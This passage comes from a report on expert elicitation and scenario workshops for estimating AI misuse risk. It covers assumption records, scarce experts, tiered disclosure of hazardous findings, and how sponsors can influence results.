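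They also wanted modellers to record the assumptions behind every figure, with the evidence for each, so that someone can tell which no longer hold. A key-assumption check in a workshop would supply much of this record. They generally agreed that estimates should be updated when new evidence appears, not only on a fixed schedule. For the fraud team, a new kind of false claim or a much more capable AI model would be a reason to ask the panel again.

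Other gaps need better measurement. Jackson and colleagues describe expert elicitation as partly a way to compensate for evaluations that don't capture real attacks. If so, the money for another panel may be better spent on a realistic trial. Trials can also test one part of a risk model, such as how much AI helps novice hackers, even when nobody can test the whole model. The practitioners disagreed about how detailed models should be, and some doubted that extra detail was worthwhile when the data are so poor.

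These views come from a small group, and the report mostly describes agreement in general terms, without vote counts. Some of the people who wrote it also developed the two modelling approaches it compares. Many of the problems they list affect their own work, which makes the list more persuasive.

### Scarce experts, hazardous information and sponsors

Both methods draw on the same small pool of people. The practitioners thought that few people have both the deep knowledge of a field, such as virology, and the understanding of AI that useful estimates require. A workshop can combine the knowledge of a virologist and an AI researcher by putting them in the same room, but each panel member has to give their own estimate. An organiser with only 12 experts may do better to invite five to the workshop and keep seven for the panel. The seven can then judge the workshop's ideas without defending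 their own, though each group will be less varied.

Both methods can also produce dangerous information when they succeed. A workshop may find a new and practical way to misuse AI that criminals would want to know about, and a detailed risk model shows which steps of an attack are hardest. The Oxford workshop used the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not say who said it. This protects the speakers but doesn't stop participants from spreading a dangerous idea.

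The practitioners preferred tiered disclosure, in which the public would see the main conclusions and trusted technical bodies would see the detailed scenarios and figures. They also suggested legal protection for people who report a risk in good faith before a defence exists. However, secrecy weakens both methods, because outsiders can't find the factor that a secret model omits or check whether a secret forecast was accurate. Organisers can reduce this problem by recruiting reviewers with security clearance who had no part in the original work.

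Sponsors can influence an elicitation by choosing the questions and baselines, and a workshop by choosing the participants and starting scenario, even if they don't change any answers. Goldstein and Sastry point out that employees who think their company wants to release a product may play down its risks or avoid testing for new kinds of misuse. Outside testers may be more independent, but nondisclosure agreements could discourage them from speaking publicly.

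Non-profit sponsors have interests too. The Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, supported the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. Among respondents who answered both relevant questions, 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. The researchers state that supporters don't determine their conclusions, and there is no sign in the figures that they did. But a sponsor that wanted faster development might have funded more questions about the harms of delay.

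Jackson and colleagues report support for separating the organisations that help developers from those that audit them, and they list random assignment of evaluators as a research topic. Smaller projects can publish all their questions, including the ones they dropped, and the full list of people they invited. They can also let a critic of the sponsor write some of the questions or one of the starting scenarios. If the critic's version leads to the same decision, the sponsor's influence probably had little effect.
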